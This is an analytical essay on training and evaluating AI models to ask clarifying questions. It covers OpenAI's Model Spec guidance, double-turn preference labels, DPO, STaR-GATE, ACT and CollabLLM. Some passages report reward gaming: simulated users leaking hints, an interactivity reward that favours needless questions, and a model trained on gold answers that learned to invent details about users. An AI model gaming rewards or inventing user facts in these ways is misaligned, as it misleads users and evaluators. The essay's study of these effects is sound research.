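OpenAI's basic principle there is close to the ask-or-answer rule. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first look for the missing information in the context, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should typically "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what else would help. It should ask first if a wrong assumption would have serious consequences or the task is too unclear. One of OpenAI's examples of a serious mistake is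 sending an ex a text message meant for a spouse.

OpenAI also recommends that the assistant state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question. When it does ask, it should start on the work at the same time if possible. OpenAI's worked examples show which questions it considers worth asking.

| Request | What OpenAI recommends | What OpenAI marks as a violation |
|---|---|---|
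| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and shared memories | Write a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams | Guess San Francisco without any context |
| Translate Python code to JavaScript and output only code | Translate it, with a comment stating the assumed environment | Ask where the code will run |
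| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine | Guess ibuprofen |

OpenAI treats Rochester and the Giants differently, although each name has several possible meanings. It doesn't explain why, but the calculation suggests a reason. Users who say Rochester probably mean the one in New York far more often than any other, while two of the three Giants teams are major American ones, and a full roster is a lot to read for the wrong sport. OpenAI also accepts a direct answer about the San Francisco team if the assistant's memory shows that the user is a fan.

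The football request from May 2024 resembles the Giants example, for which OpenAI accepts either a question or a comprehensive answer. By that standard, GPT-4 could have asked which sport the user meant or named a player from each. Its reply, which listed two soccer players without mentioning that the user might have meant another sport, would violate the standard.

OpenAI sets no limit in this section on how many questions the assistant may ask at once, and its recommended reply about the Valentine's card contains three.

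In the JavaScript example, the reason to guess is different: the instruction comes from a developer who wants only valid code and may feed it straight into another program. A clarifying question would break that program, and there may be nobody to answer it. A model that serves both developers and chat users therefore has to learn to ask about a missing detail in chat but guess the same detail when a developer wants only code.

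OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* describe changes concerning teenagers and false premises, among other things, but none concerning clarifying questions. Both updates also included smaller edits that the summaries don't list.

### From guidance to behaviour

Published guidance is weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps refining its systems to follow it more closely, which implies that the systems don't yet follow it fully. The section on clarifying questions is only a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so companies that build products on the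 models can replace it with their own instructions.

If OpenAI's models followed the guidance, they would often answer first, but they would state their assumptions and ask about requests like the one for the Giants' roster. The guidance can therefore help explain a low clarification rate, but not silent guesses when other readings are just as likely. Su and Cardie's test can't show whether GPT-4.1 was following the guidance, because the scoring didn't separate stated assumptions from silent guesses.

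OpenAI's priorities also conflict with binary grading. In the Model Spec's section on uncertainty, the company ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Binary grading gives the two right answers 1 point and everything else 0. Training on these scores therefore doesn't favor giving no answer over giving a confident wrong one, although OpenAI ranks no answer two places higher.

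Commercial pressure seems to favour fast answers too. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's default thinking time because, according to its release notes, it had found that users prefer faster responses. In March it promoted GPT-5.4 as delivering what the user asked for "with less back and forth". A clarifying question delays the answer and adds a turn, so a developer trying to make chats faster and shorter has a reason to discourage such questions, although neither statement is specifically about them.

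Fewer turns are an improvement only if the answer is right. In Dai and colleagues' shopping test, GPT-5.4 usually finished quickly with the wrong product, though a smaller model that had longer conversations did little better.

GPT-5.4 also came with a feature that could reduce the time lost to wrong guesses. In ChatGPT, the model can show a plan before it finishes its reply, and the user can redirect it while it works. A user who sees a wrong assumption in the plan can correct it without waiting for the finished answer. This saves the most time on long tasks.

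### The case for answering first

The main argument for answering first is that the user can correct the answer. A first attempt also gives people something to react to. Someone who can't describe the website they want may see at once that a draft is too formal. That person would answer questions poorly beforehand, because they haven't formed their preferences yet.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulations suggest that corrections can replace some questions, and Shaikh and colleagues' logs show that real users often do correct assistants. But logs like these contain only the failures that users noticed.

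In a small test reported by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, Mahnoor Faisal of the technology magazine XDA gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same five vague tasks, with memory switched off. When asked to build a company website, ChatGPT immediately produced a working page based on its own assumptions. Claude first asked about the business and the features it needed, then built a site for a fictional café. Faisal judged that Claude's site fitted the task better.

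That result is not surprising, since the user had given Claude details that ChatGPT had to invent. A fairer comparison would use a second version from ChatGPT, made after the user had supplied the same details, so that each site took two messages from the user. ChatGPT didn't always guess. When Faisal asked for help choosing between an iPad and an e-ink tablet, it offered an interactive questionnaire to narrow down her needs. As Centrum.cz points out, five tasks without systematic repetition aren't enough to rank the assistants. Its account also doesn't identify all the versions tested.

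Stating assumptions has a limit, as the website example shows. An assistant can easily mention that it took "Rochester" to mean the city in New York. But a website depends on dozens of choices about customers, services and prices, and the full list would be too long for most people to check. One question about what the business does could replace many of those assumptions.

The argument that users can correct wrong guesses also depends on users noticing mistakes, and they often don't. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who got immediate recommendations caught at most 61% of the planted mistakes. In the earlier example, which used invented costs of 2 for an unnoticed error and 0.5 for a repair, an assistant that is 90% sure does better by answering first only if users catch more than two-thirds of its wrong guesses.

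Asking first does not protect against this, since the people in that experiment who had answered questions accepted even more of the flawed recommendations. An assistant that asks a clarifying question should still state the assumptions it makes afterwards, especially when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

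## Labelling preferences by simulating the user's next turn

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to single-turn labels in which the annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the assistant's final answer, and only then chooses which reply was better. They call this a double-turn preference because the assistant has taken two turns before the annotator judges it.

They didn't hire annotators to do this. They simulated them, using questions for which people had already recorded the acceptable answers.

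### How one label comes about

Suppose four people send the football request. Two mean soccer, one means American football and one means Australian rules football. The assistant's two candidate replies are the direct answer "Cristiano Ronaldo" and the question "Do you mean soccer or American football?"

The direct answer satisfies the two soccer fans, so it scores 2/4. The clarifying question is scored after each person replies to it and the assistant answers them separately. The soccer fans and the American football fan get the players they wanted. The fourth person has no suitable reply, so counts as unsatisfied. The question scores 3/4 and is therefore the preferred response.

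Now suppose the four people ask for the capital of France. They all want "Paris", and they get it whether or not the assistant asks a clarifying question first. Both replies score 4/4, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer.

The tie-break also penalises useless questions. Zhang and colleagues' conference poster includes the candidate response "Are you asking about a specific time period?" The users reply that they mean now, and the assistant names Ronaldo, the same answer it would have given without asking. The question satisfies the same people as the direct answer but takes an extra turn, so the direct answer is preferred.

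In symbols, the score of a clarifying question is

score = (1/*k*) Σ EM(*ŷᵢ*, *yᵢ*),

where *k* is the number of users, *yᵢ* is the answer user *i* wants and *ŷᵢ* is the final answer that user gets. EM stands for exact match and is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets its score in the same way, except that every user receives the same *ŷ*.

The method penalises asking only through the tie-break. With the earlier values of 0.1 for answering a question and 0.5 for repairing a wrong guess, a question is worthwhile only if it satisfies at least 20 percentage points more users than the direct answer. The football question meets this threshold, satisfying 75% of users against 50% for the direct answer. But if a direct answer satisfied 90% of users and a question satisfied all of them, the label would favour the question even though the 10-point gain is too small to justify asking.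 The later paper *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead gives the assistant explicit penalty coefficients to take into account.

### From recorded answers to simulated users

The questions come from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches with answers from up to five annotators each, and from AmbigQA, which adds other interpretations of some of those questions. Each distinct accepted answer has its own simulated user. The question about the wedding on *Grey's Anatomy* has two users, one who wants season 5 and one who wants season 7.

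This loses how common each reading is. In the football example, the two soccer fans would become a single user, and the direct answer would satisfy one user in three instead of two people in four. AmbigQA also accepts both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m." as answers to when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Hardly anyone who asks this wants the time of day, but the simulated user who does counts as much as the one who wants the date.

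Zhang and colleagues needed a model that asked clarifying questions before they could compare such questions. They gave GPT-4 a request with several possible answers and had it write a question to tell the answers apart, plus the user reply that would lead to each one. For "where were the olympic games held in greece", GPT-4 asked whether the user meant the ancient or the modern Games. The answer is Olympia for the ancient Games and Athens for the modern ones.

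They prepared 4,000 training requests whose possible answers came from AmbigQA's annotators and another 4,000 whose possible answers came from sampling Llama 2 repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning on this material produced separate models for asking a question, for playing the user and for answering after the user's reply. The labelling then works as follows:

1. The first model writes six clarifying questions for a new request. A model trained to answer immediately supplies one direct answer.
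2. The program creates one simulated user for each accepted answer.
3. Each user replies to each clarifying question. The user model sees the request, the question and the answer that this user wants.
4. The answering model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
5. The program scores every candidate by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer.
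6. The ranking becomes a set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and DPO trains the model on them.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version that always asks, using only pairs comparing one clarifying question with another. They trained a second version that can either ask or answer, using pairs that include the direct answer.

Most of the requests used for preference training had one simulated user. Only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one distinct answer, and some of those answers differ only in format, such as a car's weight in kilograms and in pounds. With a single user, a clarifying question can beat the direct answer only if the direct answer is wrong and the exchange leads to the right one. The labels for these requests therefore teach the model to ask when it would otherwise get a fact wrong, whether or not the request is ambiguous.

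### The loss that DPO minimises

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for reply *y* to request *x*, and π_ref is the model before preference training, the model that best achieves this goal is

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same relationship as the earlier formula for the odds of asking after training. Solving it for the reward gives

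*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

As in the earlier formula for annotators' choices, only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both replies, so it cancels, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

*L* = −log σ( β log[π_θ(*y_w*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_w*|*x*)] − β log[π_θ(*y_l*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_l*|*x*)] ).

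- *x* is the request, *y_w* the preferred reply and *y_l* the rejected one. For the football request, *y_w* is the clarifying question and *y_l* is "Cristiano Ronaldo".
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to a reply.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more or less likely a reply has become.
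- β is again the penalty for drifting, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the direct answer. The difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Because the loss has fallen only slightly, training on this pair keeps moving the model in the same direction. The effect weakens as the preferred reply's ratio rises relative to the other's, and is strongest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

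Zhang and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, because minimising that version would make the rejected replies more likely, yet their results improved.

DPO uses only the order of each pair, so it discards the simulation's measure of how much better the preferred response was. For example, if a clarifying question satisfies three users and the direct answer satisfies two, the resulting training pair is the same as if the question had satisfied four and the direct answer none.

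### Results when the model always asks

The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions. Annotators had found one answer for 788 of them and an average of 3.7 answers for the other 1,172. GPT-4 played the user, with instructions to reply briefly without stating the intended answer, and to give no reply if none was possible. The program also discarded any reply that contained the intended answer word for word.

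The score is the F1 between the system's answers and the accepted ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. For a system that asks, this is essentially the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A system that gives one direct answer has a lower maximum score when a question has several accepted answers. If there are three and the system names one of them, its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 50. The researchers therefore also let the direct model give as many answers as there were users, but its overall score hardly changed.

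| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| To ask, plus DPO on single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| To ask, plus DPO on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on double-turn labels gave the best result for all three models, 4.4 to 5.6 points above training on rankings from Starling, a single-turn reward model. Starling's rankings helped Llama 2 but made almost no difference to the other two models.

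The double-turn method has an advantage in this comparison besides the extra turn, because its labels depend on the accepted answers, which Starling doesn't have when it ranks questions. A fairer comparison would give a single-turn judge the same answers and ask which question best separates them. Such a judge might choose nearly as well without any simulation. The double-turn labels also came from the same kind of trivia question as the test, while Starling is a general-purpose reward model.

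Simulating the next turn wasn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that used the same simulated replies but ranked each question by how probable the accepted answers became, instead of generating a final answer and checking it. That version scored 27.2 with Llama 2, slightly below the single-turn reward model, and 35.9 with Llama 3, close to the full method.

The Llama 2 result also depends heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning. The double-turn method scored 25.9 with only the questions based on AmbigQA's answers, 28.3 with only those based on Llama 2's own answers, and 32.8 with both. For Llama 3 the corresponding scores were 34.9, 36.4 and 36.5, so the extra examples mattered much less.

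The experiment also doesn't test whether single-turn labels make assistants guess. Starling only ranked clarifying questions against each other, and the models in the last three rows of the table asked every time, so the results are about which question to ask.

### Why clear requests improved too

Scores rose about as much on clear questions, which have only one reading, as on ambiguous ones. If clarifying questions helped only by resolving ambiguity, scores on the clear questions should not have risen.

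| Training | Llama 2, clear | Llama 2, ambiguous | Llama 3, clear | Llama 3, ambiguous | Gemma, clear | Gemma, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 25.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 31.0 | 21.6 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| Single-turn reward model | 31.0 | 25.7 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 25.7 |
| Double-turn labels | 38.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

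On clear questions, double-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by about 7 points for each model. The advantage is smaller on ambiguous questions, at 2.5 points for Llama 2, 5.0 for Llama 3 and 2.9 for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues take the gains on clear questions as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

A less flattering explanation is that the simulated user, which has access to the answer, gives hints. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for the release date of the film *Sea of Monsters*. The trained model asks whether the user means the one released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, and the simulated user replies, "The one released in 2013." The answering model then correctly gives 7 August 2013, while the direct model had said March 2010. A real person asking for the release date could not have supplied the year.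 The check for leaked answers missed this because the reply contained only part of the date.

Other hints are subtler. When asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the direct model names only Kailash Satyarthi. The trained model asks which individual or organisation won it, which essentially repeats the user's question. The simulated user replies "The individuals who won", and the plural shows there was more than one winner. The answering model then adds Malala Yousafzai. In an example about the number of islands in Micronesia, the simulated user's reply mentions "islands and islets", and the accepted answer is "607 islands and islet".

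Training on double-turn labels would reinforce questions that draw out useful hints as much as questions that resolve real ambiguities. Most of the training requests had a single simulated user who knew the one accepted answer, so the labels favored whichever question led the answering model to that answer.

Hints are probably not the only cause. In one example, a user asks about the release of an episode of a video game, the trained model asks which platform they mean, and the user says all platforms. That reply contains no information about the date, yet the answer changes from a wrong date to the right one. The wrong date came from the direct model and the right one from the answering model. The direct model had learned from the same examples as the answering model, but with the clarifying questions and replies removed. For the request "who won the red army or the white army", its training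 data included both armies as answers, with nothing to explain the contradiction. This may have made it a weaker baseline.

A weak baseline could explain part of the rise from 25.4 to 31.0 when Llama 2 began asking clarifying questions, but not the further rise to 38.3. Every version that asks uses the same answering model, so only the questions and the replies to them changed.

Some of the gain may be legitimate. AmbigQA's annotators often missed readings. Min and colleagues found that the answers of two annotators working independently agreed only to an F1 of 60.8, though a later check by other annotators improved the lists. A question labelled clear may therefore have a second reading that a clarifying question could rule out. Asking about the unit or the level of detail could also help, because the score depends on matching the wording of the accepted answer.

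Researchers could test how much of the gain comes from hints by giving the simulated user one of AmbigQA's more specific questions, such as when Meredith and Derek legally marry, instead of the answer. For a clear request, the prompt would then contain no information beyond the request itself, so any remaining gain could not come from facts in the prompt. The simulator might still supply the answer from its general knowledge, though.

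The simulator that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used is a step in this direction. It receives the intended reading and must dismiss any question it can't answer from the background provided. But that background can include the facts the assistant is looking for, so the instruction doesn't entirely rule out hints.

Instructions to the simulator are a weak safeguard. M R and colleagues told their simulated user to reveal one detail at a time, but in one of the two conditions they audited, 31% of its answers revealed two or more hidden details, though nearly all of those details were on the topic of the assistant's question. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) notes that asking a simulated person whether they know something doesn't settle the matter, because the model can deny having knowledge that it uses. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that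 simulated participants in experiments answer more accurately than people do.

Zhang and colleagues used a small model to simulate the user in training and GPT-4 in testing, so that the assistant wouldn't adapt to the habits of one simulator. But the small model had learned from replies written by GPT-4, and both simulators are given the answer the user wants. An assistant that learned to get hints about that answer from one would probably get them from the other.

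### Letting the model choose whether to ask

A real assistant should not ask about every request, so the version that can choose whether to ask is more relevant. Llama 2 asked on 12% of the test questions after supervised fine-tuning alone and on 56% after DPO on double-turn labels, for an average of 1.56 assistant turns. The share rose from 40% to 57% with Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% with Gemma.

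Labels based on later turns can therefore make a model ask much more often. This fits the suspicion that preference labels help determine whether assistants ask, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether single-turn labels make a model ask less. They could have had Starling rank the direct answer alongside the six questions and trained the same model on those rankings. A drop in its clarification rate would have been direct evidence that single-turn labels train models to guess.

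The extra questions improved the answers only modestly. Llama 2's F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3, Llama 3's from 28.2 to 29.1 and Gemma's from 20.3 to 24.6. All three scored well below the versions that always ask, as one would expect if asking helps even on clear requests.

They are also below what a coin could achieve. Suppose a program sent a random 56% of requests to the Llama 2 model that always asks and the rest to the one that always answers. Its expected F1 would be

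0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1 = 27.7,

compared with 24.3 for the model that chooses. The same calculation gives about 31 for Llama 3 and 29 for Gemma, again higher than the choosing versions. Learning to do both jobs seems to have made these small models worse at each, and their judgement about when to ask was not good enough to make up for it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the model's choice of when to ask mattered by having the same Llama 2 model ask about randomly chosen requests at the same overall rate. F1 fell from 24.3 to 23.4, so choosing when to ask added 0.9 points.

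The model's choices also didn't follow the human labels closely. It asked about ambiguous questions and answered clear ones in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choice. On a test of this size, luck alone can move such a figure by about a point. These figures imply that the model asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones, a difference of only 5 points. A program that always asked would agree with the labels 59.8% of the time, because 59.8% of the test questions are ambiguous.

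This is roughly what one would expect from the training data. Most requests had only one simulated user, so the labels rewarded the model for asking when its own answer would be wrong. Annotators instead judged whether the question had more than one answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried PPDPP, a method that uses a separate model, trained on the ambiguity labels themselves, to decide between asking and answering. Its decisions matched human annotators' labels 59.0% of the time, and by the same arithmetic it asked on about 61% of ambiguous questions and 44% of clear ones. Although it recognised ambiguity more accurately, F1 was no better than before (23.9) when its decisions controlled Llama 2, perhaps because Llama 2 often couldn't use the user's reply.

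In the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference, Zhang and colleagues claim a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. The claim must refer to direct-answer accuracy, since PPDPP did better on their other measure, agreement with the human labels. Direct-answer accuracy counts a decision to answer directly as right only if the request is clear and the answer is correct. Llama 2 scored 61.9% on it, PPDPP 57.7% and random choice 55.4%.

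This measure strongly favours asking. Judging by the published scores for random choice, only about one question in ten, or fewer, meets both conditions, so a program that always asked would score around 90%. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether a model avoids needless questions. The comparison with random choice is still fair, since the model and random choice asked equally often, and it suggests that the model could predict, to some extent, when its own answer was likely to be right.

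### The answer after the question

A double-turn label depends on both the clarifying question and the answering model. If the user replies "American football" and the answering model names the wrong quarterback, the question loses credit even though it was a good one. That is reasonable when the assistant can't use the reply. But the label is then specific to that answering model, and the same question might be preferred with a better one.

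Zhang and colleagues used a separate answering model so that differences in the scores would reflect only the questions. Merging the asking and answering models into one, as a normal assistant requires, lowered F1 from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma, but kept most of the gain over answering directly.

Other evidence also suggests that small models struggle at this stage. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on conversations about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask 68% and 71% of the time. But even when they made the right choice, Llama's final answers to ambiguous questions were correct only 28% of the time, and Qwen's only 18%.

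Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is answering correctly after the user has clarified. Their figures probably overstate this, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" whenever the model asked about anything other than the missing information annotators had identified. Some of the wrong answers must therefore have resulted from the model asking the wrong question. Double-turn labels are meant to correct that error, while supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate questions.

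### Replies the method left out

The candidates in these experiments were a short answer or a single clarifying question. They did not include a reply that answers each reading, which would often have won under the method's own rules. "In soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo; in the NFL, Joe Burrow" satisfies everyone that the clarifying question about football satisfied, and it takes one turn instead of two, so the tie-break would favour it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reply with several answers may be better when there are only a few readings.

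Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to give that kind of reply using only the same sort of data, a set of accepted answers for each request. Their model writes out each reading of the request with its answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it would write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

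For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of accepted answers that the list covers. For a clear request, it is the share of the list that is correct, so inventing extra readings lowers the reward. Saparina and Lapata report better coverage of the accepted answers than the methods they compared against. No simulated user takes part, so hints from one can't inflate the result. Saparina and Lapata allow for up to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more.

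The method also allows only one question, so the model has to answer even if the user's reply is vague or reveals a second ambiguity. The simulated users either give a usable reply or none at all. Unlike the users in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, they never contradict themselves or lose patience. The labels therefore don't reflect how a person would feel about the question, beyond the preference for fewer turns.

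All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues started from the pretrained versions because the finished chat versions might already have been trained on the test material. Their results therefore don't show whether a few thousand double-turn labels would change the habits of a finished assistant that has already been through preference training. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has since used a simulated user to train models with 27 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions.

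Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work on other tasks, given several annotators' expected outputs for each request and a suitable way to score a match. Both are easy to get for trivia, where the right answer is a few words long. A cover letter has no list of accepted versions, and two people who want the same letter would word it differently. Someone would have to decide what each simulated user wants and whether a whole letter satisfies them. That would be closer to STaR-GATE, which gives its simulated users personas instead of target answers.

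## Training on whole simulated conversations

Double-turn preferences are based on only the next exchange, and they require answers short enough for a program to check. Other researchers have simulated longer conversations, and some have trained models on requests with no single right answer, such as for advice or an article. These researchers differ mainly in how they judge whether a simulated conversation went well.

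### A model answer for each user

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to find out about the person behind an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview. The method uses three language models:

- The Questioner, Mistral 7B, is the assistant in training.
- The Roleplayer, Mixtral 8x7B, plays a user from a short description of a person's life, which the Questioner never sees.
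- The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the description and the request and writes a "gold" answer, the reply this person should ideally get.

One description is of Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. Her gold answer about job interviews says that hers will probably be virtual and that she should check her internet connection. A question that reveals where she works makes this answer more probable, and the method uses that change in probability to choose between conversations. Each round of training has four steps:

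1. For every pair of request and description, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations, each with up to three questions.
2. The program keeps the conversation *s* with the highest log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*), where *t* is the request, *g* is the gold answer and *p* is the probability according to the original Questioner.
3. The current Questioner writes its own answer at the end of that conversation.
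4. Supervised fine-tuning trains a fresh copy of the original Questioner on the questions and the answer.

The test used 50 new requests and ten new descriptions. GPT-4 read each description and compared the trained model's answer with the original model's, both written after a conversation with the user. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer in 72% of about 300 comparisons, which is well beyond chance.

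Most of the gain seems to come from better answers rather than better questions. When the original model answered using the trained model's conversations, the win rate was only 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use what the user said. If so, the questions may have improved more than these figures show.

Without step 3, the model learned to ask but lost the ability to answer, and its win rate fell with each round. Training on the gold answers instead also failed. Those answers contain facts from the description that never came up in the conversation, so the model learned to invent details about its users.

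The gold answers also may not reflect what users want. Zara's gold answer includes advice to prepare for unexpected interview questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving", because her description mentions an anonymous correspondent. Asking about her private life would make this answer more probable without helping her get the job. GPT-4 wrote the gold answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured such personal touches in both roles.

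The win rate was lower when other models played the user, at 65% with Mistral 7B and 62% with Gemma 7B. The method may not need a powerful Oracle, since Llama 3 8B reached 65% after one round when it played all three parts, close to the 66% it reached when GPT-4 wrote the gold answers. However, the researchers fixed the length of the conversations, so the method teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask.

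### Labels for asking and answering

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, focused on the decision to ask. Their method, ACT, starts from conversations with labels showing whether the assistant should ask or answer at each point. In one conversation, the user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, but the financial table under discussion covers two years. The preferred reply asks which year the user means. Gemini Ultra writes the rejected reply, which takes the opposite action, in this case answering immediately.

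During training, the model also writes its own reply to each request. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, its reply becomes the rejected example. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user responds to any question and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer. The whole conversation becomes the preferred example if the answer is close enough to the correct one, and the rejected example if it isn't. DPO trains the model on the updated pair.

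ACT's starting model was Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback's preferences. Shaikh and colleagues used the same datasets when they found that preference training made clarifying questions less well placed. ACT therefore tests whether a model can still learn to ask clarifying questions after that kind of training.

The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) on PACIFIC, the collection that includes the IMFT conversation. The ordinary DPO baseline was trained to prefer replies from a larger Gemini model over those from a smaller one, whether or not the replies contained a question.

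| Training | Conversations used | Choosing to ask or answer | All final answers | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 50 | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| ACT | 50 | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 250 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 250 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 250 | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

With 50 training conversations, ACT was much better than fine-tuning at deciding when to ask, but its final answers were hardly better overall because most requests in PACIFIC are clear. Its advantage in deciding shrank as the training data grew. On requests for database queries, ACT produced the right result 44% of the time with 50 conversations, compared with 22% for fine-tuning. With 250, the figures were 52% and 51%. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63%. On these two tasks,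 ACT seems most useful when labelled conversations are scarce.

On a third task, answering questions about passages from the Abg-CoQA dataset, ACT improved the model's answers more than its decisions about when to ask. After training on 250 conversations, the model's final answers scored 75 out of 100 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 60 after fine-tuning and 71 after ordinary DPO. But it scored 53 for choosing between asking and answering. If 12% of the questions were ambiguous, as the published scores suggest, a program that never asked would score about 47.

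Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. Without the simulated continuation, the score for choosing to ask barely changed, from 82.2 to 81.4, but the score for answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. So the labels were enough to teach the model when to ask, but it learned to use the reply from simulating the rest of the conversation.

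The labels are also the method's main weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the need for clarification as objective, and that noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

### The expected result of a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did without labels for asking. They scored each possible reply by simulating what might happen next:

score of reply *m* = E[*R*(conversation so far + *m* + what follows)].

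*R* is the reward for a whole conversation:

*R* = task success − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, so the middle term penalises long conversations. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who wants an article, a program or the solution to a maths problem. It can see the goal, which for an article is the finished text, but is told to start with vague demands. For each candidate reply, the method simulates three continuations of up to two turns and averages their rewards. The averages are used to train Llama 3.1 8B, either to rank replies for DPO or as rewards for PPO.

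For programming and maths, the penalty coefficient *λ* is 0.0005 per token, so a question and reply totalling 100 tokens reduce the reward by 0.05. A correct solution adds 1. Leaving interactivity aside, such a question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. But the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and trained models generated about 2,400 tokens per conversation in the maths test. In many conversations, a further question may therefore not have reduced the reward.

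The interactivity term also rewards questions directly. A language model rates the conversation, and its instructions reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". An assistant can therefore score higher by asking questions even if the answers don't improve its work.

The table compares the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO during live simulation. The article score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches the target article.

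| Model | Articles (BLEU) | Programs that pass (%) | Maths problems solved (%) | Interactivity, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The researchers report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The largest is in maths, where the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Interactivity rose far more, but it was part of the training reward.

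On the article task, looking ahead worked better than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward had the same components. The two methods can favor different replies. In one programming example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM asks about the details first.

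A model that judged each reply separately rated the guess as more helpful than the question. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the guess was wrong and the question had not yet led to any code. The question scored much higher only after the program had simulated two or three more turns. Single-turn labels would come to favour guesses in this way, though this is one example judged by a language model.

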